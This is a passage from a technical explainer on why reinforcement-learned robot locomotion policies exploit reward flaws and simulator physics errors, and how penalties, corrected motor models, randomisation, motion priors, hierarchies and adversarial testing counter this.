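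Even in Fu and colleagues' study, an energy penalty was not enough on its own. All ten runs trained on flat ground produced tilted, unstable gaits, and natural gaits appeared only when the ground was slightly uneven. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) describes energy penalties alone as usually insufficient, and adds penalties for collisions, abrupt commands and a tilted trunk.

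Designers can also limit the reward a policy gets from an exploit. *DeepTransition* (2023) caps each command's reward for forward progress, because the policy might otherwise exploit the simulated physics to reach unrealistic speeds. The cap removes the benefit of going too fast, but a robot can still exploit inaccuracies in the physics to move at the permitted speed.

### When standing still wins

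Effort penalties discourage the intended movement along with the unwanted kind. Suppose the humanoid in the example walking reward needs commands of 0.1 per motor to stand and 0.2 to walk well at 1 metre per second. Early in training, it might use commands of 0.3 to shuffle along at 0.3 metres per second. The squared commands then add up to 0.17 for standing, 0.68 for walking and 1.53 for shuffling. If the robot never falls and the contact penalty is zero, its reward per step depends on the weight of the effort penalty:

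| Effort weight | Standing | Clumsy shuffling | Good walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 4.98 | 5.22 | 6.18 |
| 0.24 | 4.96 | 5.01 | 6.09 |
| 0.8 | 4.86 | 4.15 | 5.71 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 0.79 | 4.21 |

With a weight of 0.8, good walking still scores highest, but a robot has to shuffle before it can walk, and shuffling scores less than standing. Training may therefore stop at standing, a poor local optimum. With a weight of 3, standing scores highest, so better training can't produce walking. Standing begins to outscore walking at a weight of 1.25/(0.68 − 0.17), or about 2.5.

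Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe both sides of this problem. On the four-legged ANYmal, low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural motion, and high ones left the robot standing. They solved it by multiplying every penalty by a factor $k$ that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1 during training:

$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}.$$

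The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 updates and 0.94 after 1,000. In the humanoid example, a penalty weight of 0.8 would start at 0.24, where shuffling scores slightly more than standing. The robot could then improve its gait as the penalties rose. With a final weight of 3, the robot would still end up standing.

A robot loses less reward by standing still when the requested speed is low. The walking reward in *Bridge the Gap* (2025) is $2\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e$ is the speed error in metres per second. A robot that stands still gets only 0.04 of the possible 2 points when the requested speed is 1 metre per second, but 1.40 when it is 0.3. At the lower speed, walking adds at most 0.6 points, so a modest increase in penalties can cancel the gain.

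Heavier penalties can make the total reward negative, and then the best policy is to fall and end the episode, as happened in one of Singh's learned simulators. *Shape Your Body* (2026) prevents this by replacing a negative total with zero before adding a bonus for staying up. However, all movements with negative totals then score the same, so the reward doesn't favor those closer to walking.

Penalties usually reduce a robot's performance before they stop it altogether. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), weights of 3 to 4 on power loss saved more than 30 per cent of the power but slightly reduced speed accuracy, and training failed with weights above 10. The robot in *LoComposition* (2026) learned to walk at every weight tested, but with stronger penalties it crossed less difficult terrain.

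A failing policy can also appear energy-efficient, because a robot that climbs less uses less energy. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) therefore compares energy only between episodes with the same number of steps climbed. In this comparison, the strongest penalty cut energy from 740 to 505 joules for one step. Most of the loss in reliability came with the smaller penalties.

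The safe range for a penalty's weight can be narrow. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), where an AI agent ran rounds of training experiments on a four-legged robot, stability penalties improved speed tracking up to a weight of 10 and ruined it at 12. Raising the weights on speed tracking increased the total reward to 174 but made the tracking worse. Total reward is therefore a poor way to compare policies trained with different weights.

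*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) automates the choice of weights by adjusting them during training to keep the robot within set limits. In the same study, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded only for forward speed tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85 per cent chance of breaking a limit.

### Correcting the simulator

Penalties can stop an exploit from increasing reward, but they leave the simulator's physics error in place. Engineers can instead correct the error, which for walking robots often means modelling the motors more accurately.

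Tan and colleagues measured how much this mattered for the Minitaur robot. They trained 100 controllers in the original simulator, 100 in the same simulator with random disturbances, and 100 with random disturbances in a simulator with corrected models of the motors and delays. They then ran the three controllers with the best simulated scores from each group three times each on the robot. All nine did well in simulation, but on the robot only those from the corrected simulator came close to their simulated scores. This was a demanding test, because picking the top 3 of 100 by simulated score tends to select controllers whose scores overstate their real performance (the optimiser's curse).

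The original simulator made each motor meet its target by the end of every time step, so simulated motors stayed steady at gains that would make real ones oscillate. Tan's team found that correcting only the motors or only the delay was not enough.

ANYmal's motors are harder to model because they drive the joints through springs. One earlier model had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its velocity and position error at that moment and over the previous 0.02 seconds. They collected the training data in under four minutes by moving the real robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 hertz.

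The team then trained walking policies with three different motor models and ran them on the robot. With policies trained on ideal motors, or on a hand-built model that the team had tuned for more than a week, the robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. With the policy trained on the network, the robot followed speed commands for five minutes without a failure. Another policy ran it at 1.5 metres per second, 25 per cent faster than ANYmal's previous record.

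Like other learned simulators, a learned motor model is less accurate outside its training data. The network's typical error rose from 0.74 newton-metres on held-out recordings to 0.97 on movements by the trained policies, though a model that assumed an ideal motor had an error of 5.74 on the same movements. If the recordings covered too few frequencies, the simulated joints oscillated unnaturally. The method also needs torque sensors, which most commercial robots lack.

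Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, did without them. They replayed recorded torques in simulation and used reinforcement learning to train a network that adds whatever torque keeps the simulated joint close to the recorded motion. They wanted to be able to use simple rewards, such as one for throwing a ball as far as possible. They regard such rewards as especially easy to exploit when the simulated physics is wrong.

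On a real arm fixed in place, the throwing policy trained in the unmodified simulator moved erratically and never threw the ball. Policies trained with randomised motor gains and friction were unstable too. The policy trained with the corrected motors threw farthest and came closest to its simulated distance. Mounted on a 60-kilogram four-legged robot, the arm later threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly farther than in simulation.

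During development the athletic movements broke two links of the arm, and the team had to reinforce it. Better motor modelling couldn't have prevented this, because the simulator didn't model the arm's strength and the reward had no term for it.

### Randomisation and its limits

Domain randomisation trains the controller across varied simulators, so an exploit that works in only a few of them earns little reward on average, even though the simulator's errors remain. It does not fix flaws in the reward. If the reward favours falling over, a tall body can still earn it by toppling, whatever the friction or motor strength.

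Randomisation can make a policy too cautious because the same movement has to work in every version of the simulation. Tan's team varied the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. A robot on level ground slips if its acceleration exceeds the coefficient times gravitational acceleration. That limit is 4.9 metres per second squared on the most slippery floor and 12.3 on the roughest. A policy that must never slip and can't tell the floors apart can't exceed 4.9 on any of them.

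Tan and colleagues saw this trade-off in simulated tests. Controllers trained with randomisation scored more consistently when conditions changed, but lower on average, and controllers trained without it scored higher in the conditions they had trained for. The team therefore based its randomisation ranges on measurements and added only small margins. A policy can recover some of the lost performance if it can estimate its conditions from recent motion. Fu's A1 used an extra network to do this, estimating properties such as friction and payload.

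As Bogdanovic's team argued, randomisation can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, the 2026 study of the humanoid TOCABI, gives a mathematical explanation. Changing a simulator's parameters $p$ has the same effect as keeping them fixed and adding a torque at the joints:

$$\bar M\ddot q + \bar C + \bar G + \bar\tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s;p).$$

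The left side describes the unvaried robot, with terms for inertia, velocity-dependent forces, gravity and contact. The extra torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ depends on the robot's state $s$, and the simulator's equations fix its form. For example, varying a joint's damping $b$ adds a torque of $-b\dot q$, which is zero whenever the joint is still. A springy gearbox adds $-k(q-q_0)$, which can be nonzero even then. With a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian and a displacement of 0.1 radians, this torque is 25 newton-metres, and no value of $b$ can reproduce it in a motionless joint.

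The researchers replaced randomised parameters with torques from small neural networks. They never trained these networks. Each episode used new random weights, so the disturbance depended on the robot's state in a different way each time. Disturbances reached 50 newton-metres, and half the simulated robots trained without any. For comparison, the team trained other policies with randomised parameters or with simple random forces. It then asked each policy to walk at 0.8 metres per second in a different simulator, with and without unfamiliar springs at the joints:

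| Training method | Speed without springs (m/s) | Speed with springs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised parameters | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Neural-network torques | 0.83 | 0.36 |

The real TOCABI robot walked about equally well with all three methods on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with randomised parameters fell, some trained with random forces stayed up, and all those trained with neural-network torques stayed up. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the comparison rests on only a few training runs and the randomised-parameter policies were slow even before the team added springs. In another test under ordinary conditions, however, the three methods followed commands about equally well.

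*PolySim* (2025) trains a humanoid in several physics engines at once. The policy then can't depend on one engine's version of friction or impact, but it can still depend on an omission all the engines share, such as the lack of gear backlash.

### Rewarding natural movement

A motion prior rewards the policy for resembling recorded or modelled natural movement. In its simplest form, a tracking reward, the policy follows a reference motion moment by moment:

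$$r_{\text{track}} = \exp\!\big(-k\,\lVert q_{\text{ref}}(t) - q(t)\rVert^2\big),$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the reference posture at time $t$ and $k$ sets how strict the reward is. A humanoid gliding on its hips would lose this reward at every step, whether it was exploiting a reward flaw or a physics error. Penalties and simulator corrections each depend on someone anticipating the problem, whereas a reference motion rules out most odd movements without anyone having to list them.

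This protection depends on a good reference. If the robot can't perform the reference motion, training produces a different one, as with Bora's leg lift. The reference may also be worse than what the robot could do. Fey and colleagues first trained their robot to follow commanded movements, and in simulation it could then throw a ball by following a hand-designed motion. When they continued training with a reward for the throw itself, it threw much farther. The continued training also reintroduced the reward they considered easy to exploit, so it depended on the corrected motors.

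Adversarial motion priors are less strict, because they reward a general style instead of a particular posture at each moment. Training includes a second network, the discriminator $D$, which learns to output 1 for movements from the recordings and −1 for movements by the policy. It judges two consecutive states at a time, and the policy receives a style reward of

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\!\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big].$$

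The style score is 1 for a movement the discriminator classifies as a recording, 0.75 for one it can't classify ($D=0$), and 0 for one it classifies as the policy's. Escontrela and colleagues gave style a weight of 0.65 and the task 0.35. If the task score is scaled to a maximum of 1, a vibrating robot that matches its target speed perfectly but has a style score of 0 gets a total reward of 0.35. A dog-like gait with a task score of 0.9 and a style score of 0.75 gets 0.80.

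The recordings lasted only 4.5 seconds, but the policy also worked at speeds they didn't include, and on the real robot it changed gait as it sped up. However, the discriminator receives only positions and velocities, not torques or contact forces, so a gait that looked like a dog's trot but drew energy from false contacts in the simulator could still earn the full style reward.

The evidence on recent humanoids is less direct. The TOCABI team chose a modelled prior over an adversarial one because adversarial training can be unstable and tends to work poorly on rough ground and for sideways steps when recordings are limited. In the modelled prior, a formula calculates where each foot should land, and the policy is rewarded for placing it there. At a requested speed of 0.8 metres per second, the formula gives a step of 0.4 metres every half second.

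With this prior and the neural-network torques, 99.7 per cent of 2,048 simulated humanoids stayed upright for 20 seconds when commanded to walk at 0.4 metres per second. The share fell to 98.4 per cent when the team widened the variations beyond those used in the comparison training. These figures show that a current humanoid can walk reliably with a modelled prior, but they don't show how much the prior contributed, because all the methods in the study used the same kind of footstep guidance.

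### A pursuit game without a prior

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (November 2026) trained simulated humanoids to play tag without any reference movement. Each policy controls the 29 joints of a Unitree G1 50 times a second and plays against earlier versions of itself. A pursuer gains 5 points for coming within half a metre of the evader, which loses 5. A robot that falls or leaves the arena loses 10. The only other terms are a small penalty at the joint limits and a slight reward for closing or widening the gap, so nothing penalises effort or abrupt commands.

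The robots learned to sprint, dodge, lunge and dive, and they often moved in unusual ways. Hogg and colleagues suspect that some of these movements exploit the simulator's contact model, but they haven't yet determined which are exploits and which are poor play.

The rules could explain some of the diving even if the simulated physics were accurate. The program counts a robot as fallen only when its torso tilts by more than 70 degrees or its pelvis drops below half a metre. A pursuer that dives and gets close enough for a tag before then collects 5 points, and the tag ends the episode before the pursuer can lose 10 points for falling. A real robot would still hit the floor. If the designers want a pursuer that stays on its feet, this is a reward flaw, and a better contact model wouldn't fix it.

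The game shows that competition can produce varied movement without recordings, but it isn't a controlled test of motion priors. The team trained with one random seed, on flat ground and only in simulation, and did not compare the result with a policy trained on reference movements.

### Finding what the remedies missed

Running a finished policy in a second simulator is one way to look for exploits. If the pursuit players' odd movements stopped working in an engine with a different contact model, that would support Hogg's suspicion but not prove it, because a legitimate movement can also fail when friction or timing changes. A policy that passes may still depend on an error common to both engines.

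Engineers can also rerun the policy with a shorter time step, which should shrink an advantage that comes from time-step errors but not one that comes from a reward flaw. Another check is to compare the robot's gain in mechanical energy with the work its motors have done. On level ground, without springs or outside pushes, the gain can't exceed the work, so any excess must come from the simulator.

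Random tests can miss serious weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary policy to make a simulated ANYmal fall. The robot's walking policy came from Rudin's published code. The adversary could push the body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. It made the robot fall every time, while four kinds of standard push test caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

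The team also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to topple the robot using joysticks. Each had five minutes and could push the robot and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their average times to a fall ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An adversary with similar limits toppled it in 1.4 seconds.

A much stronger walking controller, which had helped a team win a robotics competition in underground terrain, also had weaknesses. The adversary could send speed commands, falsify the robot's sense of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and apply small forces to its feet. No single type of interference made the robot fall, but every combination of two did. The real ANYmal also lost its balance when misleading commands were combined with orientation errors. With the errors limited to 2 degrees, both the simulated and the real robot stayed up.

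Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller, with a 5 per cent chance of facing the adversary instead of ordinary random disturbances. New adversaries could no longer topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its speed tracking hardly changed. Random disturbances alone had not given this protection. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons still fell when an adversary pushed with the same maximum force.

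An adversary is also found by search, so it needs the right reward. When Shi's team rewarded it only for lowering the walking policy's score, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. Early versions also switched between extreme disturbances, much as many motor policies switch between extreme actions, until the team penalised this. The team also trained some adversaries to cause self-collisions and excessive torques. But a robot that glides stably on its hips would pass any test that checks only for falls.

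Someone watching the robot would notice the hip-glide immediately, but watching is less useful for detecting jitter of a degree or so, or for judging contact forces. Plots of torque, power and contact force show some of what an observer would miss. In Escontrela's comparison, the vibrating policy had one of the best speed records, but its cost of transport at low speed was nine times that of the policy trained with penalties.

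Trials on hardware are the most direct test for simulator exploits, but they don't rule out degenerate movement that is physically possible. A real humanoid could still walk with its waist twisted to the limit, as Bora's simulated one did. Hardware trials are also slow, and a few successful runs don't establish a low failure rate. If a controller completes nine runs out of nine, which is the combined record of Tan's best controllers, its true failure rate could still be as high as 28 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The policies that most need checking may also be too dangerous to run on a robot, as the vibrating one was.

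## Policies that command movement instead of motors

With penalties, better motor models and motion priors, a single policy still handles both the task and the joints. Engineers can instead have a high-level policy choose movements for the task, such as a walking speed or a place to put a foot, and a separate controller compute how to move the joints. If training finds degenerate solutions because the policy controls the joints, this hierarchical design should remove most of them.

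### How the levels divide the work

*Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a small two-legged robot that finds its way through a maze with corridors 40 centimetres wide. A navigation program sends a forward speed and a turning rate to a previously trained walking policy, which converts them into target positions for 14 joints. The walking policy responds the same way whether the commands come from a language model or a person at a keyboard, so engineers can replace the navigation program without retraining the policy. The humanoid in *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* (2026) uses the same kind of velocity command and has walked more than 70 metres outdoors, over stairs and rough ground.

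Engineers usually train the lower level first and then freeze it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2019) describes training both levels together, with no preset meaning for the requests that the upper level sends to the lower. Steering emerged in these requests without anyone specifying it. Joint training gives less protection against degenerate movement, because the lower level can still learn any movement that raises the reward.

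With a frozen lower level, the high-level policy gives far fewer commands than a joint-level policy, and usually changes them too slowly to command rapid vibration. The lower level also filters what reaches the motors. If it is a fixed rule $\pi_L$ that turns the robot's state $s$ and a request $g$ into joint commands, the commands available to the high-level policy are

$$\{\pi_L(s,g) : g \in G\},$$

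where $G$ is the set of permitted requests. If no request makes a walking controller glide on its hips, the high-level policy can't learn to glide, however much reward gliding would earn. But if some request makes the controller draw energy from a false contact force, that movement is still available.

### The same reward with and without a hierarchy

*SkillBlender* (Kuang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid on tasks with only one or two reward terms, such as the distance between its hands and their targets. One policy, trained with PPO, set the joint targets directly. A hierarchical policy instead combined pretrained skills, drawn from walking, reaching, squatting and stepping. It gave each skill a goal and weighted each skill's output separately for each joint.

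| Task | Policy | Final error (cm) | Average tilt | Torque (N·m) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach distant points | joints | 1.6 | 14° | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| Reach distant points | skills | 2.1 | 3° | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| Press a button | joints | 1.9 | 27° | 31.7 | 39.8 |
| Press a button | skills | 0.9 | 2° | 16.8 | 20.3 |
| Close a cabinet | joints | 0.0 | 19° | 37.2 | 65.4 |
| Close a cabinet | skills | 0.0 | 7° | 13.6 | 16.0 |

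Both policies did these easy tasks almost perfectly, but the joint-level policy leaned over and used roughly two to four times as much power. Kuang and colleagues call its extreme postures reward hacking. This is fairly direct evidence that a hierarchy can reduce degenerate movement under the same task reward.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the skills were trained with many extra reward terms for gait and smoothness and the joint-level policy had none. Penalties alone greatly reduced energy use in Escontrela's four-legged robot, so part of the benefit may come from the penalties used to train the skills. A fairer test would train the joint-level policy with the same penalties.

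Two further experiments show that the benefit depends on how tightly the lower level restricts movement. Normally the skills' weights for each joint add up to 1, so if two skills set a knee to 0.4 and 0.6 radians, the blended target lies between them. Without this rule, each weight could take any value from 0 to 1, and the target could be anywhere from 0 to 1.0 radian. When Kuang and colleagues removed the rule, average torque in a box-pushing task rose from 15.0 to 50.6 newton-metres, about the same as under joint-level control.

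With a controller that imitates whole-body human movement in place of the skills, the robot tilted by 12 degrees when reaching for distant points, nearly as much as under joint-level control. A controller that can follow almost any posture rules out few degenerate solutions. All these results come from simulation.

### Training a walking robot without legs

If another controller moves the legs, the high-level policy may not need simulated legs. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) with three four-legged robots: the Unitree A1, the Unitree AlienGo and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Each robot had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera and knowledge of its own position. The policy commanded a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate once a second.

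The team trained policies in two kinds of simulation. In the simpler kind, the program calculated where the requested velocity would take the robot and teleported it there, or left it in place if the move would cause a collision. In the other, a walking controller converted the requested velocity into joint torques 240 times a second, and a physics engine simulated the legs and their contacts. The team used both kinds in two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, with three training runs for each combination. It tested every policy in 1,100 episodes set in 110 scanned buildings.

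The policies trained by teleporting did best overall, even in tests with full leg physics. The difference was most striking for the A1 in iGibson, where they reached the goal in 62.1 per cent of these tests, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained with leg physics.

The team then ran policies on a real Spot in an office lobby, using the manufacturer's walking controller. Each row of the table covers 15 real runs. A near-collision means coming within 20 centimetres of an obstacle. For the last row, training included random velocity errors based on 6,000 measurements from the real robot.

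| Training | Success, simulated lobby | Success, real lobby | Requests per real run | Near-collisions per real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg physics, Habitat | 60% | 40% | 108 | 41 |
| Leg physics, iGibson | 20% | about 67% | 77 | 13 |
| Teleporting, Habitat | 93% | 100% | 26 | 3 |
| Teleporting with measured errors, Habitat | 80% | 100% | 23 | 3 |

On the real robot, the range for the policies trained with leg physics was 40 to about 67 per cent. A caption in the paper gives 20 to 60 per cent, but that range matches the simulated lobby.

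### What the teleporting study compared

Faster simulation explains much of the advantage. Teleporting needs so little computing that those policies trained on about 500 million steps, compared with 50 million for the policies trained with leg physics. In one comparison, the teleporting policies led by 12 percentage points after three days of training, although the leg-physics policies had trained for seven. Truong and colleagues attribute the advantage to scale. That is a good argument for fast simulators, but it doesn't show how the two kinds of policy would compare after the same number of steps.

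The team also trained the leg-physics policies with a different walking controller from the one used in the main tests, which was too slow for training. In extra tests with the training controller, teleporting still did better in every combination except the A1 policies trained in iGibson. The 62.1 to 24.2 result therefore depends on the change of controller.

More important for degenerate solutions, both kinds of policy requested velocities, and neither commanded the joints itself. The study varied the physics beneath the policy. *Streamlined Robot Training*, a summary of the work, also notes that the team made no comparison with end-to-end control, in which one policy turns sensor readings directly into joint commands.

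Training with leg physics made policies depend on the simulator they were trained in. A1 policies trained this way in Habitat succeeded in 49.8 per cent of tests there but 22.3 per cent in iGibson. Between 12 million and 50 million training steps, the gap in success rate between simulators grew from 7.8 to 27.2 percentage points on the A1 and from 5.7 to 8.1 on AlienGo. On Spot it rose from 14.0 to 21.6 and then fell to 15.6.

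This is overfitting, but a policy can overfit without exploiting the simulator. On the real Spot, the leg-physics policies requested low speeds and often got stuck near obstacles. Truong and colleagues suggest that they had adapted to simulated legs that were unstable at high speed, a problem the real robot didn't have. If so, the policies weren't exploiting the simulator, because they gained nothing from its error. The iGibson policies did better on the real robot than in the simulated lobby, whereas a policy that relied on an exploit would do worse.

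A cleaner experiment would train three kinds of policy on the same task: one that commands joints under leg physics, one that commands velocity under leg physics, and one that commands velocity while the simulator teleports the robot. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of whether the policy or a walking controller controls the joints. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of the simulator. The experiment would need to match training steps in one set of runs and computing time in another, and use the same walking controller in training and testing. It would also need to give the joint-level policy the same penalties that shaped the walking controller, and count unwanted movements as well as successes.

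The study still supports the narrower conclusion that a navigation policy can learn without simulated legs, and therefore can't exploit errors in how their contacts are simulated. This approach requires a good walking controller, such as the one Boston Dynamics supplied for Spot. Truong and colleagues add that teleporting can't teach walking itself or skilled handling of objects.

### Sliding along walls

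A simulator that doesn't model legs can still have loopholes. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied navigation policies that could only move forward 25 centimetres, turn or stop. In the Habitat simulator at the time, a robot that hit a wall slid along it. The policies learned to use this to take what appeared to be shortcuts through solid obstacles. The real robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, stopped when it touched a wall.

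Habitat's way of measuring distance increased the benefit of sliding. It counted each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if the robot had slid around something. If a robot slid 12 centimetres along one side of a corner and 12 along the other, it travelled 24 centimetres, but the program recorded 17. The score rewarded short paths, and some recorded paths were shorter than the shortest possible route around the obstacles.

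The team tested nine policies in a real room and in a scanned copy of it, in 810 total runs. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Turning off sliding in the simulated tests raised it to 0.844. The policies were clearly exploiting the simulator, though they never controlled a joint. Truong and Dhruv Batra worked on this study and the later one with legged robots, in which the simulation moves the robot by teleporting it and leaves it in place when it hits something.

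Sliding has continued to distort results. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found that Habitat still allowed it by default. One design succeeded in 83.6 per cent of episodes when the team trained and tested it with sliding, and 31.7 per cent without. Part of the drop is to be expected, because a robot that can't slide often gets stuck and has to turn away from the wall. A design whose vision network had been pretrained to judge relative position fell only from 90.5 to 81.7 per cent.

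### Faults in the lower controller

Even a good walking controller follows requests imperfectly. The humanoid in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) had a typical velocity error of 0.46 metres per second and fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated runs of 30 seconds. *Skill-Nav* (2025) therefore replaces velocity requests with waypoints, which suffer less from such errors because a robot that walks too slowly still has the right destination.

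Errors become a bigger problem when the high-level policy can learn to cause them. During training it tries many requests, including some that the lower controller has never received. In *VisualMimic* (2025), the high-level policy requests positions for key points on a humanoid's body, and its exploration easily went beyond anything found in human movement, which destabilised training. The researchers trained the lower controller with random errors of up to about 50 per cent in its requests. They also limited each number in a request to

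$$\mu \pm 1.64\,\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation in the lower controller's training. For a bell curve, this range covers about 90 per cent of the values.

Limiting each number separately still permits unfamiliar combinations, such as every number at its limit at once. Combinations can matter a great deal. The strongest walking controller that Shi's team attacked withstood each type of interference alone but failed against every pair. Shi and colleagues also stress that their attacks were small, so keeping requests within the normal range does not guarantee safety.

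A navigation policy searches for requests that bring the robot to its goal in the same way that an adversary searches for requests that make it fall. If rapidly alternating left and right turns caused a walking controller to make the simulated robot skid forward faster than it could walk, a high-level policy rewarded for speed could learn to request those turns, even though each request would look ordinary. Shi's attacks show that a search can find such weaknesses, but not how often a search for navigation reward would find them.

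### Rewards for reaching a place

A hierarchy doesn't correct a flawed reward, as the self-driving cars that parked on the slip road showed. The navigation reward in Truong's study gives 10 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.03 for a collision. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one request a second, a robot 20 seconds from its goal gains about 0.08 points by arriving a second sooner:

$$10\,(0.99^{19} - 0.99^{20}) \approx 0.08.$$

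A bump that saved one second would therefore be worth more than twice its penalty. When the robot teleports, a bump saves no time because the simulator leaves the robot where it is. This rule hides a weakness in the reward, which could favour scraping along walls in a simulator that allowed sliding.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues (2025) had to prevent degenerate solutions at both levels of their hierarchical controller. The low-level policy moves a four-legged robot's feet to requested footholds. Its reward included terms for keeping feet on earlier targets, not slipping and moving smoothly, all of which a robot can earn by standing still. The team added a reward for swinging the legs to prevent this.

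The high-level policy needs no training of its own. It picks the footholds for which the critic, trained alongside the low-level policy, predicts the most future reward. With this objective alone, the robot would step in place, so the team added a term for progress in the desired direction. Choosing the highest prediction also tends to select footholds whose reward the critic overestimates, another case of the optimiser's curse.

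With these additions, the hierarchy earned higher normalised rewards than an end-to-end policy on 10 of 12 simulated terrains, averaged over five runs each. Both policies adjusted a ready-made trotting pattern, so neither had to discover a gait. The result favours planning footholds, but provides little evidence about a policy with free control of the joints.

### What the separation costs

A restriction that excludes unwanted movements can also exclude useful ones. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller et al., 2022) compared two ways of instructing a policy that controls the joints of a simulated ANYmal. One policy followed a requested velocity, as the lower level of a hierarchy does. The other received a target position and a time limit, and could choose its route and speed. The table shows the hardest version of each terrain that each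 policy crossed at least 95 per cent of the time.

| Terrain | Requested velocity | Target position |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 48° |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.95 m |

To jump a gap, a robot has to change speed before take-off and after landing, and a velocity reward penalises both changes. However, the velocity policy received a constant command of 1 metre per second throughout the test. A high-level policy that varied the command might have done better, so the table probably overstates how much performance a well-designed hierarchy would lose.

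The freer policy also found new degenerate solutions. It earned its task reward only near the end of each six-second episode. If the reward period was too short, it learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment, which would have made a real robot crash. It also learned to wait and then sprint, because discounting reduces the weight of later effort penalties. Rudin and colleagues lengthened the reward period and penalised standing still far from the target. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) notes that policies with position rewards have generally needed extensive reward shaping to move smoothly.

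More recent work shows that a robot can jump in response to velocity commands if its lower policy has already learned to jump. *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to leap through a gate not much larger than itself. The lower policy learned from recorded animal movement to pace at low speeds and make running jumps at high ones. The high-level policy commands a forward speed and a turning rate ten times a second, and triggers a jump by increasing the commanded speed. The real robot passed through the gate in every trial, across eight different sideways gate positions.

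An end-to-end policy without the animal recordings also earned a high task reward in simulation, but it moved jerkily and hit the gate more often. End-to-end training with the recordings was unstable, and performance collapsed. The hierarchy did better on this task, but its advantage may come from learning the animal movements first, from separating the levels, or from both.

A drawback of the hierarchy is that the high-level policy can't choose between two ways of folding the legs when both have the same forward speed. Luo and colleagues rely on the animal recordings to supply a suitable one, and expect problems with tasks that need movements no animal makes.

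Engineers still use both designs. *RAVEN* (2026) describes end-to-end control as the dominant trend for legged robots, but criticizes such policies as hard to interpret and verify. *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) argues that hierarchies often treat a legged robot as a simple moving base, which wastes its agility and lets delays and errors build up between levels. The survey *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) finds hierarchies easier to interpret but says they bring their own transfer problems.

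Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GuideWalk*, combine the two designs. A route planner and a walking policy act together as a teacher, and a single policy learns to copy the joint commands they produce. Reinforcement learning then improves the copy by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}},$$

where the second term grows as the policy's joint commands depart from the teacher's. Han and colleagues include it partly to stop the policy from developing unwanted movements while it pursues the task reward. Unlike a frozen walking controller, the copying term doesn't make any movement impossible. A movement that earns enough extra reward can still outweigh it, and the weight $\lambda$ determines how much is enough.

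## Policies built on demonstrations and language models

Han and colleagues kept a walking policy close to a teacher made up of other programs, but the teacher can also be a person. Many current robot policies start by copying demonstrations, which people record by steering a robot through a task. Some are then trained further with reinforcement learning, which starts from a policy that already does the task roughly as people do.

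Policies built on demonstrations or language models don't learn from scratch, and they usually also give more abstract commands than torques or joint angles, such as a movement of the hand. These two differences can occur separately. The navigation policies that slid along walls gave abstract commands but learned from scratch, while Han's final policy commands joints but starts from a teacher. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network, usually pretrained on images and text, that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. It typically combines both differences, so if a VLA moves more sensibly than a joint-level policy trained from scratch, that alone doesn't show that abstract commands helped.

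### What demonstrations protect against

Copying, also known as behaviour cloning, makes the demonstrators' commands more probable. It minimises

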